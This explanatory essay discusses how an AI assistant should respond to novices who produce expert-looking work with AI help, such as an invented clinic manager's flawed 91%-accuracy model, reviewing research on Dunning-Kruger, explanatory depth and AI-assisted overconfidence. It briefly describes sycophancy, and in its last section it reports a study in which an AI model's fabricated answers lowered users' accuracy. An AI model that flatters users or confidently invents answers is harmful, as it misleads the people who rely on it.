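# How an AI assistant should treat novices who have gained quick, shallow expertise

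## The question and the terms it needs

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, explains ideas and writes text or computer code in conversation with a user. People now use assistants to work in fields they never studied, and within days a newcomer can talk fluently about statistics or produce a manuscript that looks like a trained person's. Some of this work is good, but some has a flaw that a specialist would spot at once and the newcomer cannot see. Often nobody else has read the work when the newcomer asks the assistant to judge it, so the companies that build assistants have to decide how an assistant should answer. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people judge their own ability, and most of the vocabulary for this question comes from them.

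In an invented case, a woman who manages an outpatient clinic has no training in statistics. Missed appointments cost the clinic money, so she spends two weeks of evenings talking the problem through with an AI assistant, which writes the code. She now has a new method for predicting which patients won't turn up, and its predictions are correct for 91% of appointments. She also has a nine-page draft with charts, and she asks the assistant whether it is ready to publish.

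Patients at her clinic keep 90% of their appointments. A rule that predicts perfect attendance would therefore be right 90% of the time, but it would be useless because it would never identify likely absentees. Her method may still be useful if it can identify them, but its 91% accuracy doesn't show that it can. She is unaware of this problem, which a statistician would raise immediately.

She is a novice, meaning a person with little training or practice in the field at hand, whatever their skill elsewhere. (She may be an excellent manager, and she probably knows things about why patients stay away that no statistician knows.) The assistant could respond to her in three ways:

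- It could warn her that people new to statistics often make errors they cannot see, and that two weeks of good conversations can feel like more knowledge than they are.
- It could withhold endorsement. Endorsement is the assistant's statement that a user's claim or piece of work is sound, and an assistant can decline to give it while still helping with the draft.
- It could use scaffolding, which is help that leaves the key step to the learner, and guide her towards checking the work. Here it might ask what score the perfect-attendance rule would get on her own data, and let her work it out.

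An assistant can combine these approaches. One reply could decline to call the draft ready, explain why and set her the check. But each approach can go wrong. A warning can be a false alarm, which is a warning or objection given to a user whose work or self-assessment was sound, and it may put a capable person off a good idea. An assistant that endorses too easily falls into sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise the user beyond what the facts support. An assistant that replies only with questions may frustrate a manager who wanted a plain answer by Friday.

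### Output, understanding, self-estimate and truth

The answer to the manager's question depends on four things: how good the draft is, how well she understands it, how skilled she thinks she is, and whether the method works. Before AI, these were usually correlated. Someone who could write a competent statistics paper generally understood statistics, knew roughly how good they were at it, and had a better than average chance of being right.

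*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes how AI breaks the link between the quality of a novice's work and the novice's own competence. A novice's essay used to read like one, but with an assistant, a novice can hand in something that looks like an expert's, because the system supplies part of the competence. Koch proposes that people then revise their opinion of themselves to match the output, while their understanding lags behind. This is a working model that still needs testing, and he built it from other researchers' studies, most of them on a narrow set of tasks.

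Koch's model does not treat the truth of the claim separately, and the clinic case requires that. A polished draft can report a false result, and a novice can have a correct result they cannot defend. Even if the manager's method does find the absentees, she could not tell a reviewer why the code splits her records the way it does, or whether the method would work at a clinic across town. An assistant would be wrong to take her shaky answers as proof that the method fails, or the method's success as proof that she understands it. If she believes she can explain how the method works but cannot when she tries, she has what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

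### Overestimation, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Ana, also invented, takes a 20-question statistics test with an assistant's help. She guesses that she got 16 right (her self-estimate), but she got 12 (her assisted performance). On a comparable test without the assistant, she gets 8 (her unaided performance).

Overestimation is a person's estimate of their score minus their actual score. On the test Ana took with help, she overestimated her score by 16 − 12 = 4. If she also thinks she could score 16 alone, she overestimates her unaided ability by 16 − 8 = 8.

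A person can make either error without the other. Ben has the same two scores as Ana. He correctly guesses 12 for the assisted test but thinks he would also get 12 alone. Carla, who has the same scores too, knows she would get 8 alone but expects 16 with the assistant. Ben will struggle when someone asks him a question at a seminar, and Carla will submit a flawed draft. Reminding them how much the assistant contributed might help Ben, but it wouldn't help Carla, who already knows.

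Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often a person is right. In Koch's example, a well-calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements is correct on about 70% of them. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. ("Metacognition" is thinking about one's own thinking.) The two are easy to confuse. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, start from a table with four cells that counts confident and unconfident answers, right and wrong. Here are two invented people who each got 12 of 20 right and each felt sure of 12 answers:

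| | Sure and right | Sure and wrong | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 11 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Emil | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Dana and Emil both have the right amount of confidence overall, but only Dana's confidence helps her tell her right answers from her wrong ones. She felt sure of 92% of her right answers and 13% of her wrong ones, while Emil felt sure of 58% of his right answers and 63% of his wrong ones. If Dana has to check her work, she can start with the answers she doubted. Emil has to check everything or get someone else to do it. A general warning to be less confident would not help him, because it would lower his trust in his right answers as well as his wrong ones.

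Fleming and Lau point out that sensitivity depends on how well the person does the task. Someone who is purely guessing cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because the right ones are luck. To allow for this, researchers estimate d′, which measures how well a person tells the correct option from the incorrect one, and meta-d′, which measures in the same units how much of that information shows up in the person's confidence. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is called metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the person's confidence uses all the information their answers used, and 0.7 means that 30% of it was lost. A novice may have poor sensitivity but good efficiency, because their self-monitoring works well but has little information to use.

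### The Dunning-Kruger effect

People who worry about overconfident beginners are usually thinking of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that those with the least skill at a task overestimate themselves the most. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested Cornell undergraduates on humour, logic and grammar and asked them how they had done. In the logic study, 45 students took a 20-question test. The bottom quarter averaged 9.6 right answers but thought they had 14.2, and they placed themselves at the 62nd percentile when they were at the 12th. The average guess across all 45 students was 13.3, close to the actual average of 12.9, so the large errors came from the bottom quarter.

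Kruger and Dunning explained this as a double burden. People use the same knowledge to write a grammatical sentence and to notice an ungrammatical one, so those who lack it make mistakes and also miss them. In a follow-up, weak students marked their classmates' grammar tests less accurately than strong students did, and they did not lower their opinion of themselves after seeing better answers than their own.

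Their last experiment is the most relevant to the clinic manager. They gave 140 students ten logic puzzles, on which the bottom quarter averaged 0.3 correct. Half of the students then spent about ten minutes on a training packet that taught the technique, while the rest did something unrelated. Students in the bottom quarter who got the training lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who didn't raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The trained students learned how to do the puzzles, looked at their old answers again and saw the errors, without anyone telling them they were bad at logic. This is encouraging for scaffolding, but the groups were small (19 and 18 people) and few skills take only ten minutes to teach.

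### Is the effect a statistical artefact?

Critics reply that Kruger and Dunning's graphs would look much the same if weak performers had no special blindness. One reason they give is regression to the mean. Suppose a student whose true level is 10 out of 20 has a bad day, scores 7, and guesses that he scored 10. The researcher puts him in the bottom group because of the 7, then subtracts the same 7 from his guess, so his bad luck looks like overconfidence.

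The other part is optimism. Suppose everybody, whatever their skill, guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, will overshoot by more than 50 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, will undershoot by about 23. That is close to what Kruger and Dunning found, even though nobody in this example has more insight than anybody else. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "noise-plus-bias" account, in which people's guesses are imprecise and drift towards a flattering default.

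The mathematics lecturer Eric Gaze and his colleagues gave 1,154 fictional people random test scores and random self-rankings, and the same pattern appeared, as he recounts in PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023). This shows that the graph alone cannot establish the theory. The simulation does not establish Gaze's conclusion that very few people are truly unskilled and unaware, because real people do not guess at random. In the humour study, self-rankings correlated with scores at 0.39.

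Kruger and Dunning anticipated the regression objection. They answered that weak students' errors were nearly four times as large as strong students', and that regression cannot explain why training changed anyone's estimate. The flattering default explains the difference in the size of the errors, but not the effect of training.

Later researchers looked for better tests. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, reasoned that if low ability damages self-assessment, people's estimates should scatter more widely at the low end, and the line relating estimate to ability should bend. They gave 929 members of the public a reasoning test and asked them to rate their own intelligence. They found no significant difference in scatter and an essentially straight line, and concluded that the effect may be much smaller than earlier work had reported.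 Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects to how they converted the ratings. Participants marked one of 25 boxes, and the researchers turned box 20 into an IQ of 135, which is the 99th percentile. Hiller argues that someone who marks box 20 more likely means "better than about 80% of people", an IQ of around 112, though he admits he is assuming what participants meant. On his reading, the conversion shrinks errors at the bottom and inflates them at the top, which could hide the pattern the researchers were looking for.

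His objection does not refute the sceptics. Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, ran two studies of creative thinking, with 425 and 317 people, and whether they found the effect depended on the statistical method. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, now describes the effect as a "negligible influence on a limited segment of the population".

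*A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) provides the best evidence on the other side. It models test-takers as estimating their ability by combining their prior opinion of it with their judgments of which answers they got right. A person who believes their ability is θ and a question's difficulty is β expects to get it right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(β − θ)). People also misjudge some of their answers, so the model includes an error rate ε, and the probability of believing an answer correct becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). At ε = 0 a person knows exactly which answers were right, and at ε = 0.5 they have no idea. If ε is the same for everyone, weak performers still overestimate their ability, because the prior pulls their estimate up. If ε is higher for weak performers, Kruger and Dunning were right that the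 cause is weak performers' poorer judgment of their own answers.

Jansen and colleagues repeated the grammar and logic studies online with about 3,500 people in each, and the model in which ε depends on the score fitted better both times. On grammar, the fitted ε falls from 0.45 for someone with nothing right to 0.35 for a perfect score, and on logic it falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Weak performers are worse at telling where they went wrong, but the difference is smaller than the popular story suggests, because strong performers are not very good at it either.

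McIntosh and colleagues measured the same ability more directly. They had 151 students and graduates solve 48 visual puzzles, used only to rank their skill, then solve 90 more and rate their confidence after each one. Ranking people on separate puzzles removes the bad-day problem, and the Dunning-Kruger pattern still appeared. Weak performers had lower metacognitive sensitivity, but their metacognitive efficiency was no worse than anyone else's, and on average they were less confident in their answers than strong performers. The researchers found that the overestimation came overwhelmingly from the low scores themselves, and they regard the classic effect as an artefact.

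Both teams found that people who do badly are worse at telling which of their answers are wrong, but they disagree about whether this is why such people overestimate their totals. McIntosh and colleagues have the better measure, because they asked about every puzzle, whereas Jansen and colleagues inferred ε from a single estimate at the end. However, the McIntosh sample was small and drawn entirely from universities. *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) took up the question again with data from a British birth cohort. An assistant does not have to wait for the dispute to be settled. Although it has no good reason to assume that the clinic manager is cocky because she is a novice, it has a fairly good reason to assume that she will not find the errors in her draft by rereading it.

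Kruger and Dunning also noted that people overestimate themselves only when they know enough to think they could produce a right answer, a limit that matters more now than it did in 1999. Hardly anyone believes they can translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. Two weeks ago the clinic manager would have put devising a statistical method in the same category. Her conversations with the assistant may have taught her enough to think she can produce right answers, but not enough to notice wrong ones. None of these experiments tested that, because everyone in them worked without AI.

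## Laboratory studies of false understanding before chatbots

The clinic manager feels that she understands her method. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher of science Petri Ylikoski (2009) distinguishes that feeling from understanding itself, which he treats as an ability. Someone who understands the method can say what would happen if things were different, for example at a clinic where half the patients stay away. The feeling is useful because people rely on it to judge when they know enough to stop looking, but if it comes too early, they stop too soon.

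Psychologists learned to produce and measure this false feeling long before chatbots, mostly in sessions that lasted an hour or less.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They first tested 16 Yale students and then larger and more varied groups. *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Ylikoski both describe the procedure:

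1. Participants learn to rate understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. The training example is a crossbow, with sample explanations that would earn a low, a middling and a high rating.
2. They rate how well they understand 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step account of how four of them work, in which each step causes the next, and then rate again how well they understood each one to begin with.
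4. They answer a diagnostic question that requires knowing the mechanism, and rate again.
5. They read a short expert explanation and rate their original understanding once more.

Ratings dropped sharply over these steps, and Ylikoski reports that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. The drop was specific to explanations of how things work, such as a toilet. When Rozenblit and Keil asked about facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta), ratings fell little or not at all, so participants did not overrate everything they knew.

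The size of the drop is easy to exaggerate. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the psychologist Julianne Wilson ran a version of the experiment with 69 students and 12 household devices. Ratings started at about 4.1 and fell by roughly half a point for the devices that students explained. An earlier study in her laboratory found a significant drop for four devices out of five, ranging from 0.37 standard deviations for a can opener to 0.83 for a car's ignition. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) replicated the effect for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

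Regression to the mean is a weaker objection here than it is to the Dunning-Kruger research. Wilson considers whether people who gave extreme ratings at first simply gave ratings closer to the average when asked again. But regression raises low ratings as well as lowering high ones, so it should leave the average of an unselected set of ratings roughly unchanged. Wilson chose in advance which devices each group would explain, without looking at anyone's ratings, and the average still fell.

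Ylikoski lists several causes that Keil suggested, and they are easy to see in the manager's situation. People confuse what they can work out by looking at an object with what they remember, and she can always scroll up. People who learn what a part is for, such as that brakes stop a car, tend to feel that they also know how it works. She knows that one block of code "scores each patient's risk", which describes its purpose. It is also hard to test oneself on an explanation, because nobody knows beforehand what a complete one looks like, and most people so rarely have to explain anything that they never find out how badly they do it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that the English question "how does this work?" is ambiguous. Someone who asks it about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know which button to press, and people may answer that easier question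 when they rate their understanding.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* says that researchers have reported the illusion in experts and children, so it is not limited to novices. Rozenblit and Keil's participants had not just crammed a subject either, since most had used zippers since they were small. Their experiments show how well people think they understand things before they learn anything new. Other researchers have studied how confidence changes after someone looks something up, watches it done or gets a little practice.

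### Taking the internet's knowledge for one's own

Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil ran nine experiments on internet search, published as *Searching for Explanations* (2015). In the basic design, some participants used the internet to answer questions such as how a zipper works, while others answered without it. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. Those who had searched rated themselves higher.

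The difference remained when Fisher and his colleagues held time and content constant, so it did not depend on searchers spending longer on the task or reading better material. It also remained when the search turned up no answer. Searchers expected their brains to be more active while they answered the later questions, so they were apparently rating the knowledge in their own heads and not just what they could find online. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, repeated the central comparison in four experiments and found that people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

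Adrian Ward's *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people, using general-knowledge questions instead of explanations. People who answered with Google's help became more confident in their own memory and thinking than those who answered alone. They also wrongly predicted that they would know more on a later test without the internet. Ben made the same mistake in the previous section when he expected to match his assisted score unaided. Ward attributes much of this overconfidence to speed, because a search engine often answers before people have finished searching their memory, so they never notice that they didn't know.

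People may overrate their understanding even without looking anything up. Wilson describes a study by Sloman and Rabb (2016), who told participants about made-up natural phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they heard that scientists understood it and that the explanation was easy to get, even though there was nothing to understand. Sloman's explanation is that people rely on groups for most of what they know and keep poor track of which parts they know themselves.

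These results matter for the clinic manager because the confidence spread to topics people had not searched for. If she has talked for two weeks about prediction, she may feel readier than she is to answer questions about sampling or study design, which never came up. But most of this evidence only compares one group's self-ratings with another's. It shows that searching raises self-ratings, but not how much people overestimate themselves, because measuring that requires comparing their ratings with their test scores.

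### Watching someone else do it

In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) showed people a short video of a skilled performance either once or 20 times, then compared expected scores with actual scores. In the dart study (193 people), one group predicted a score and another group threw. In the moonwalk study (100 people) and the computer game study (270 people), everyone predicted a score and then performed. A hundred outside raters scored the moonwalks.

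| Task | Viewings | Predicted | Actual | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart, 0 to 100 points | 1 | 34.2 | 26.8 | 7.4 |
| | 20 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 22.4 |
| Moonwalk, rated 1 to 10 | 1 | 3.17 | 3.57 | −0.40 |
| | 20 | 4.51 | 3.34 | 1.17 |
| Tracing a maze in reverse, 0 to 100% | 1 | 56.4 | 48.1 | 8.3 |
| | 20 | 67.8 | 49.2 | 18.6 |

Extra viewing raised participants' predictions of how well they would do in all three tasks, but made no significant difference to how well they did. Participants who had watched the moonwalk once predicted their performance about right, and if anything slightly underestimated it. After trying the moonwalk, 58% of those who had watched it 20 times thought they had done worse than they predicted, compared with 32% of those who had watched it once.

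Another experiment by Kardas and O'Brien makes it harder to apply these findings to chatbots, which produce mostly text. They asked 1,003 people to rate, from 1 to 7, their chance of pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes at the first attempt. People who watched a video of the trick for a minute rated their chances at 3.91 on average, compared with 3.12 for those who watched for five seconds. But people who spent a minute with written instructions rated their chances at 3.14, hardly more than the 3.01 from those who had five seconds.

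The manager has also watched a program being written line by line and then run, many evenings in a row, which seems closer to watching the video than to reading the instructions. Kardas and O'Brien found that repeated watching lets people follow what steps to take but doesn't teach them how those steps feel. In their last experiment, people who had watched a juggler and then held the pins became more modest about how much they had improved. Holding the pins took very little time and didn't teach anyone to juggle. The manager might do something comparable by changing one line of the code herself and predicting what will happen, although these experiments didn't test anything like that.

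### The beginner's bubble

Unlike the earlier studies, *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning (of the Dunning-Kruger effect), followed people who were really learning. In four of its six studies, participants learned to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. Each symptom indicated a disease only some of the time, so participants had to work out over many cases how much weight to give it.

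People became overconfident only after a few cases, when their confidence rose well ahead of their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this surge the "beginner's bubble" and traced it to theories that people formed too eagerly on too little evidence. For example, if a participant's first three patients with a rash all turned out to be infected, she might conclude that a rash means infection and feel she had discovered something. Further cases contradicted such theories, so confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved. Confidence later began to climb again.

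Their other two studies were surveys of financial knowledge outside the laboratory. Self-rated knowledge jumped among young adults and then flattened until late adulthood, whereas tested knowledge rose slowly with age. Each survey compared people of different ages at one time, so neither can show that any individual went through a bubble of overconfidence, and people born decades apart differ in many ways besides age.

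Sanchez and Dunning's evidence suggests that complete beginners are fairly sensible and that overconfidence begins after a few lessons. This fits poorly with the popular version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know nothing are the most confident. *The psychology of being a beginner*, a review of this research, also observes that learning can make beginners overconfident, when one would expect it to make them better calibrated.

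### Does explaining help?

Rozenblit and Keil exposed the illusion by asking people to explain, so the same request might also correct it. An assistant could ask the manager to describe, step by step, how her method turns a patient's record into a prediction. Whether this would help depends on whether explaining lowers people's rating of their own understanding and, separately, whether it changes their opinions or what they do next.

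There is good evidence that people rate their own understanding lower after trying to explain something, but part of the drop occurs even when they don't produce an explanation themselves. Rozenblit and Keil warned some participants at the start that they would be tested, and the drop was smaller but still significant, according to a passage from their paper quoted in *The illusion of understanding* on the blog Skeptophilia. In another study, which Wilson describes, people who only copied out someone else's explanation also lowered their ratings, though by less than people who wrote their own.

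It is less clear why explaining works. The usual account is that a person who tries to explain a zipper discovers specific gaps in their knowledge of zippers. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) tested this in three preregistered studies and found that people who had tried to explain a zipper also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Wilson found a similar effect with household devices, where her students lowered their ratings by about half a point for the devices they explained and by about 0.9 for those they had not.

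If explaining one thing makes people humbler about everything, the remedy works much like a general warning. Such a warning doesn't help someone like Emil, who is as confident in his wrong answers as in his right ones.

In Wilson's first experiment, students lowered their ratings of their own understanding more when their explanations contained fewer causal links (one part acting on another), as counted by research assistants, and when the students themselves thought the explanations less complete. People who could explain a device therefore kept more of their confidence about it, which offers some reassurance that the method avoids false alarms. But the quality of their explanations made no detectable difference to their ratings for devices they hadn't been asked to explain. In her second experiment, the count of links also dropped out of the final analysis, leaving only the students' own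 impressions of how well they had done. An assistant that uses this method would therefore do better to ask about the exact step in doubt than to ask for an explanation of something related and hope that any loss of confidence carries over.

The second experiment also tested how long the effect lasts. Of 143 students, 133 came back seven to ten days later and rated the same devices again. Their ratings had risen slightly since they wrote their explanations but were still lower than at the start. They also gave low ratings to six devices they had not seen before, which Wilson takes as a sign that the lesson carried over to new devices. That inference is shaky, because the new devices included an air conditioner and a humidifier, which people may understand less well than a zipper, and no comparison group rated them without attending the first session.

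The claim about opinions has held up less well. Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman applied the procedure to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). They asked Americans to state their positions on complex policies and rate their understanding of them, then to explain in detail how each policy would work. Afterward, participants rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Participants who instead listed reasons for their position showed neither change. In the final experiment, people who had explained a policy were less willing to donate to a group that campaigned on it.

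Explaining a policy plausibly differs from giving reasons for it. Someone who favours a carbon market can give a good reason, such as that the planet matters, without knowing anything about carbon markets. But to explain how the market reduces emissions, they have to describe the roles of permits, prices and factories in the right order.

Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio then ran three preregistered replications, published in 2021 as *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. Like Fernbach's participants, theirs reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their positions became no more moderate. Fernbach's finding on understanding still stands, but the replications deserve more weight on moderation because they were preregistered and kept closely to the original method.

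So the manager could try to explain her method, concede that she understands it less well than she thought, and still want to submit the paper on Friday. Political opinions may be hard to change this way because people hold them partly out of loyalty and values. A voter who discovers that he is hazy about carbon permits may still want the same things for the country. Whether a draft is ready depends more directly on whether the method works, so the manager might be easier to persuade than a voter, but she has also worked on the paper every evening for two weeks and wants it to be ready.

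### From an hour in the laboratory to weeks of learning

Of the people in these experiments, Sanchez and Dunning's beginners are the most like the manager. They were picking up an unfamiliar skill quickly, and they built theories from a handful of cases. Seeing more cases, some of which proved them wrong, reduced their overconfidence. The manager has had feedback too, but it was a figure of 91%, which looks like success and would have been almost the same if her method had found no absentees at all. That feedback gives her no reason to doubt her method.

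The search experiments fit her case in a different respect, because an assistant is at least as quick as Google and is present at every step. They are more relevant to what she thinks she could do alone than to how she judges the draft. If she overestimates what she could do alone, she might not notice until a reviewer asks a question or a colleague asks her to adapt the method without the assistant.

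Applying these findings to learning that goes on for weeks is guesswork. In the dart, moonwalk and maze studies, participants watched the video for less than three minutes. Wilson's students had about a week between sessions, but they spent it away from the subject, and she discarded ratings for any device they had looked up. After two weeks of steady work, the manager could be better calibrated than any of these participants, because she has had time to run into bugs and see her first ideas fail. She could also be worse calibrated, because she has picked up more half-understood terms and has more pride at stake. *Learning More Than You Can Know* points towards the second possibility for formal teaching, since it concludes that introductory education leads people to "overly expansive" assessments of what they know.

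The laboratory participants also had no stake in the subject. An experimenter picked the zipper, and no participant had told their family about it or hoped to publish on it. Most importantly, they had no work of their own to check. After their ratings fell by half a point, the experiment ended or moved on to the next device. Nobody has used these methods to show that a person who lowers her self-rating from 4 to 3.5 will then go back to her data and try the rule that predicts perfect attendance.

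## Experiments on how AI help changes people's judgement of themselves

The participants in those studies had no AI assistant. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave people an assistant and then asked them how well they had done. *Computers in Human Behavior* later published the work as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. Koch considered it the most direct experimental test available in early 2026.

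### Twenty logic problems with ChatGPT

The first study had 246 participants in the United States. They worked through 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, a 2024 model) open beside each problem. Jansen and colleagues had used the same 20 problems to study the Dunning-Kruger effect. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem before answering, and could chat for as long as they liked. They rated their confidence after every answer, and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 they had got right using the AI.

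Participants with AI help scored 13.0 on average and estimated that they had scored 16.5. Jansen's 3,543 participants, who had no help, averaged 9.5. The reported gain of three points and overestimate of four are both about 3.5 before rounding. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.7, so the participants with AI help would have done slightly better on average by copying its answers.

Jansen's participants were in a different experiment and had no bonus for judging themselves accurately. Fernandes and her colleagues therefore ran a second study with 452 people, some of whom worked without AI, and promised everyone a bonus if their estimate was close to their real score.

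| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People who worked without ChatGPT overestimated themselves just as much as those who used it, although the title of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, suggests that the AI caused the overestimation. ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 points and their estimates of those scores by 3.5, so they had a good idea of how much it helped and were as optimistic as they would have been anyway.

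The same optimism may still do more harm with AI, because people make fewer errors but miss a larger share of them. People without AI got 10.3 problems wrong and thought they had got 6.4 wrong, while those with ChatGPT got 6.7 wrong and thought they had got 2.9 wrong. Someone who expects three mistakes will probably stop checking after finding three.

After finishing, participants in the first study also estimated that ChatGPT would solve 17.7 problems alone, which was four too many. They thought they would have solved 11.6 without it, exactly what they had predicted before they started, so getting help on twenty problems did not make them think they were better at logic. Their mistake was the one Carla made in the first section, when she knew her own level but expected too much of the assistant.

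The experiment can't show whether 11.6 was realistic, because nobody who used ChatGPT then took a comparable test without it. It measured how well people judge their assisted performance, not how well they judge their unaided skill. Participants also had to message ChatGPT about every problem, whereas in ordinary use people can choose to ask only when they are stuck. About three quarters of the 11,944 messages copied all or part of the problem, and 59% of participants described relying heavily on the AI.

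Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. On a scale of 0 to 100, it averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The researchers also measured metacognitive sensitivity, here the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance is 0.5. It was low whether or not people had help, at 0.62 with ChatGPT in both studies and 0.61 without AI.

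People using newer models still overestimate their scores. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten problems, chosen so that the AI answered half correctly. Some participants saw only GPT-5's answer, some also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third group saw the full reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model. All three groups thought they had about 8 right, which was 1.7 to 2.4 too many, and people's estimates had almost no relation to their scores. Seeing the reasoning did not make the estimates more accurate. The group that saw the full reasoning overestimated the most, but it also used a different model, so the extra detail may not be the reason. Every group used AI, so the study cannot show how much of the overestimation came from using it.

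### What happened to the Dunning-Kruger pattern

Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning-Kruger effect vanished when people used AI. They concluded this by fitting a model in which a person with skill θ gets a share Φ(θ) of the problems right and believes they got a share Φ((θ + b)/σ) right. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1.

The term b is bias, and a positive b raises everyone's estimate. The term σ is noise. When σ is above 1, estimates depend less on skill and move closer to half marks, so weak performers overestimate their scores and strong performers may underestimate theirs. Without AI, σ was 1.78 in Jansen's data and 1.53 in the second study. With AI, it was 1.01 and 1.13, and the researchers could not distinguish either figure from 1.

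In the first study, the formula's value for b was 0.23 without AI and 0.45 with it. The formula predicts that, without AI, a person who gets 5 of the 20 problems right will guess about 8, and a person who gets 16 right will guess about 14.5. With AI, the predicted guesses for the same scores are about 8 and 18. AI therefore leaves the weak performer's self-judgement no more accurate, and it makes the strong performer overestimate his score instead of underestimating it.

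The first study does not show that AI makes weak reasoners as self-aware as strong ones. ChatGPT had narrowed the range of scores so much that everyone except the 110 lowest scorers got 14, 15 or 16. A score in that range reflects GPT-4o's ability more than the person's. The researchers suggest that the AI may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware of their performance". The classic graph also did not go completely flat, since the lowest scorers overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7.

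The press gave more attention to a finding about AI literacy. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical use of it. In both studies, people who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, and they scored no better. The correlation was about 0.2, so claimed technical understanding accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in overestimation.

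The questionnaire asks people to rate their own knowledge of AI and does not test it, so Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, went too far in telling Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". People who tend to rate themselves highly will overrate both their knowledge and their performance on the logic problems, even if knowing about AI has no effect on their judgement. Still, the finding gives an assistant a reason not to assume that a user who talks knowledgeably about language models is a good judge of what she has made with one.

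### Giving up "I don't know"

Participants in the logic studies had to answer every problem, but the clinic manager can admit that she cannot tell whether her draft is ready. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this kind of admission, with 3,132 people.

Researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*. Participants could decline to answer any question, and some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online so that the model would invent answers, and it was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, access to the model cut the share of questions that participants declined from 36% to 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong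 answers, the share fell from 44% to 3%.

The other three experiments added financial incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, participants saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
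| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. People with access to the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so it must have led some of them to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to questions they would have skipped.

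Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in the third experiment. Unpaid participants' confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, while paid participants' confidence averaged 37.7 and 73.5. Payment made people without AI slightly more confident but made no significant difference to those with it.

Payment made people more careful with the AI. They consulted it less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in the third experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the fourth) and got more questions right. Payment also made people with AI decline somewhat more often in the last two experiments, but not in the third. The researchers had predicted that payment would do less to encourage declining when AI was available, but found no sign of this. Even with money at stake, people with AI declined far less often than people without it.

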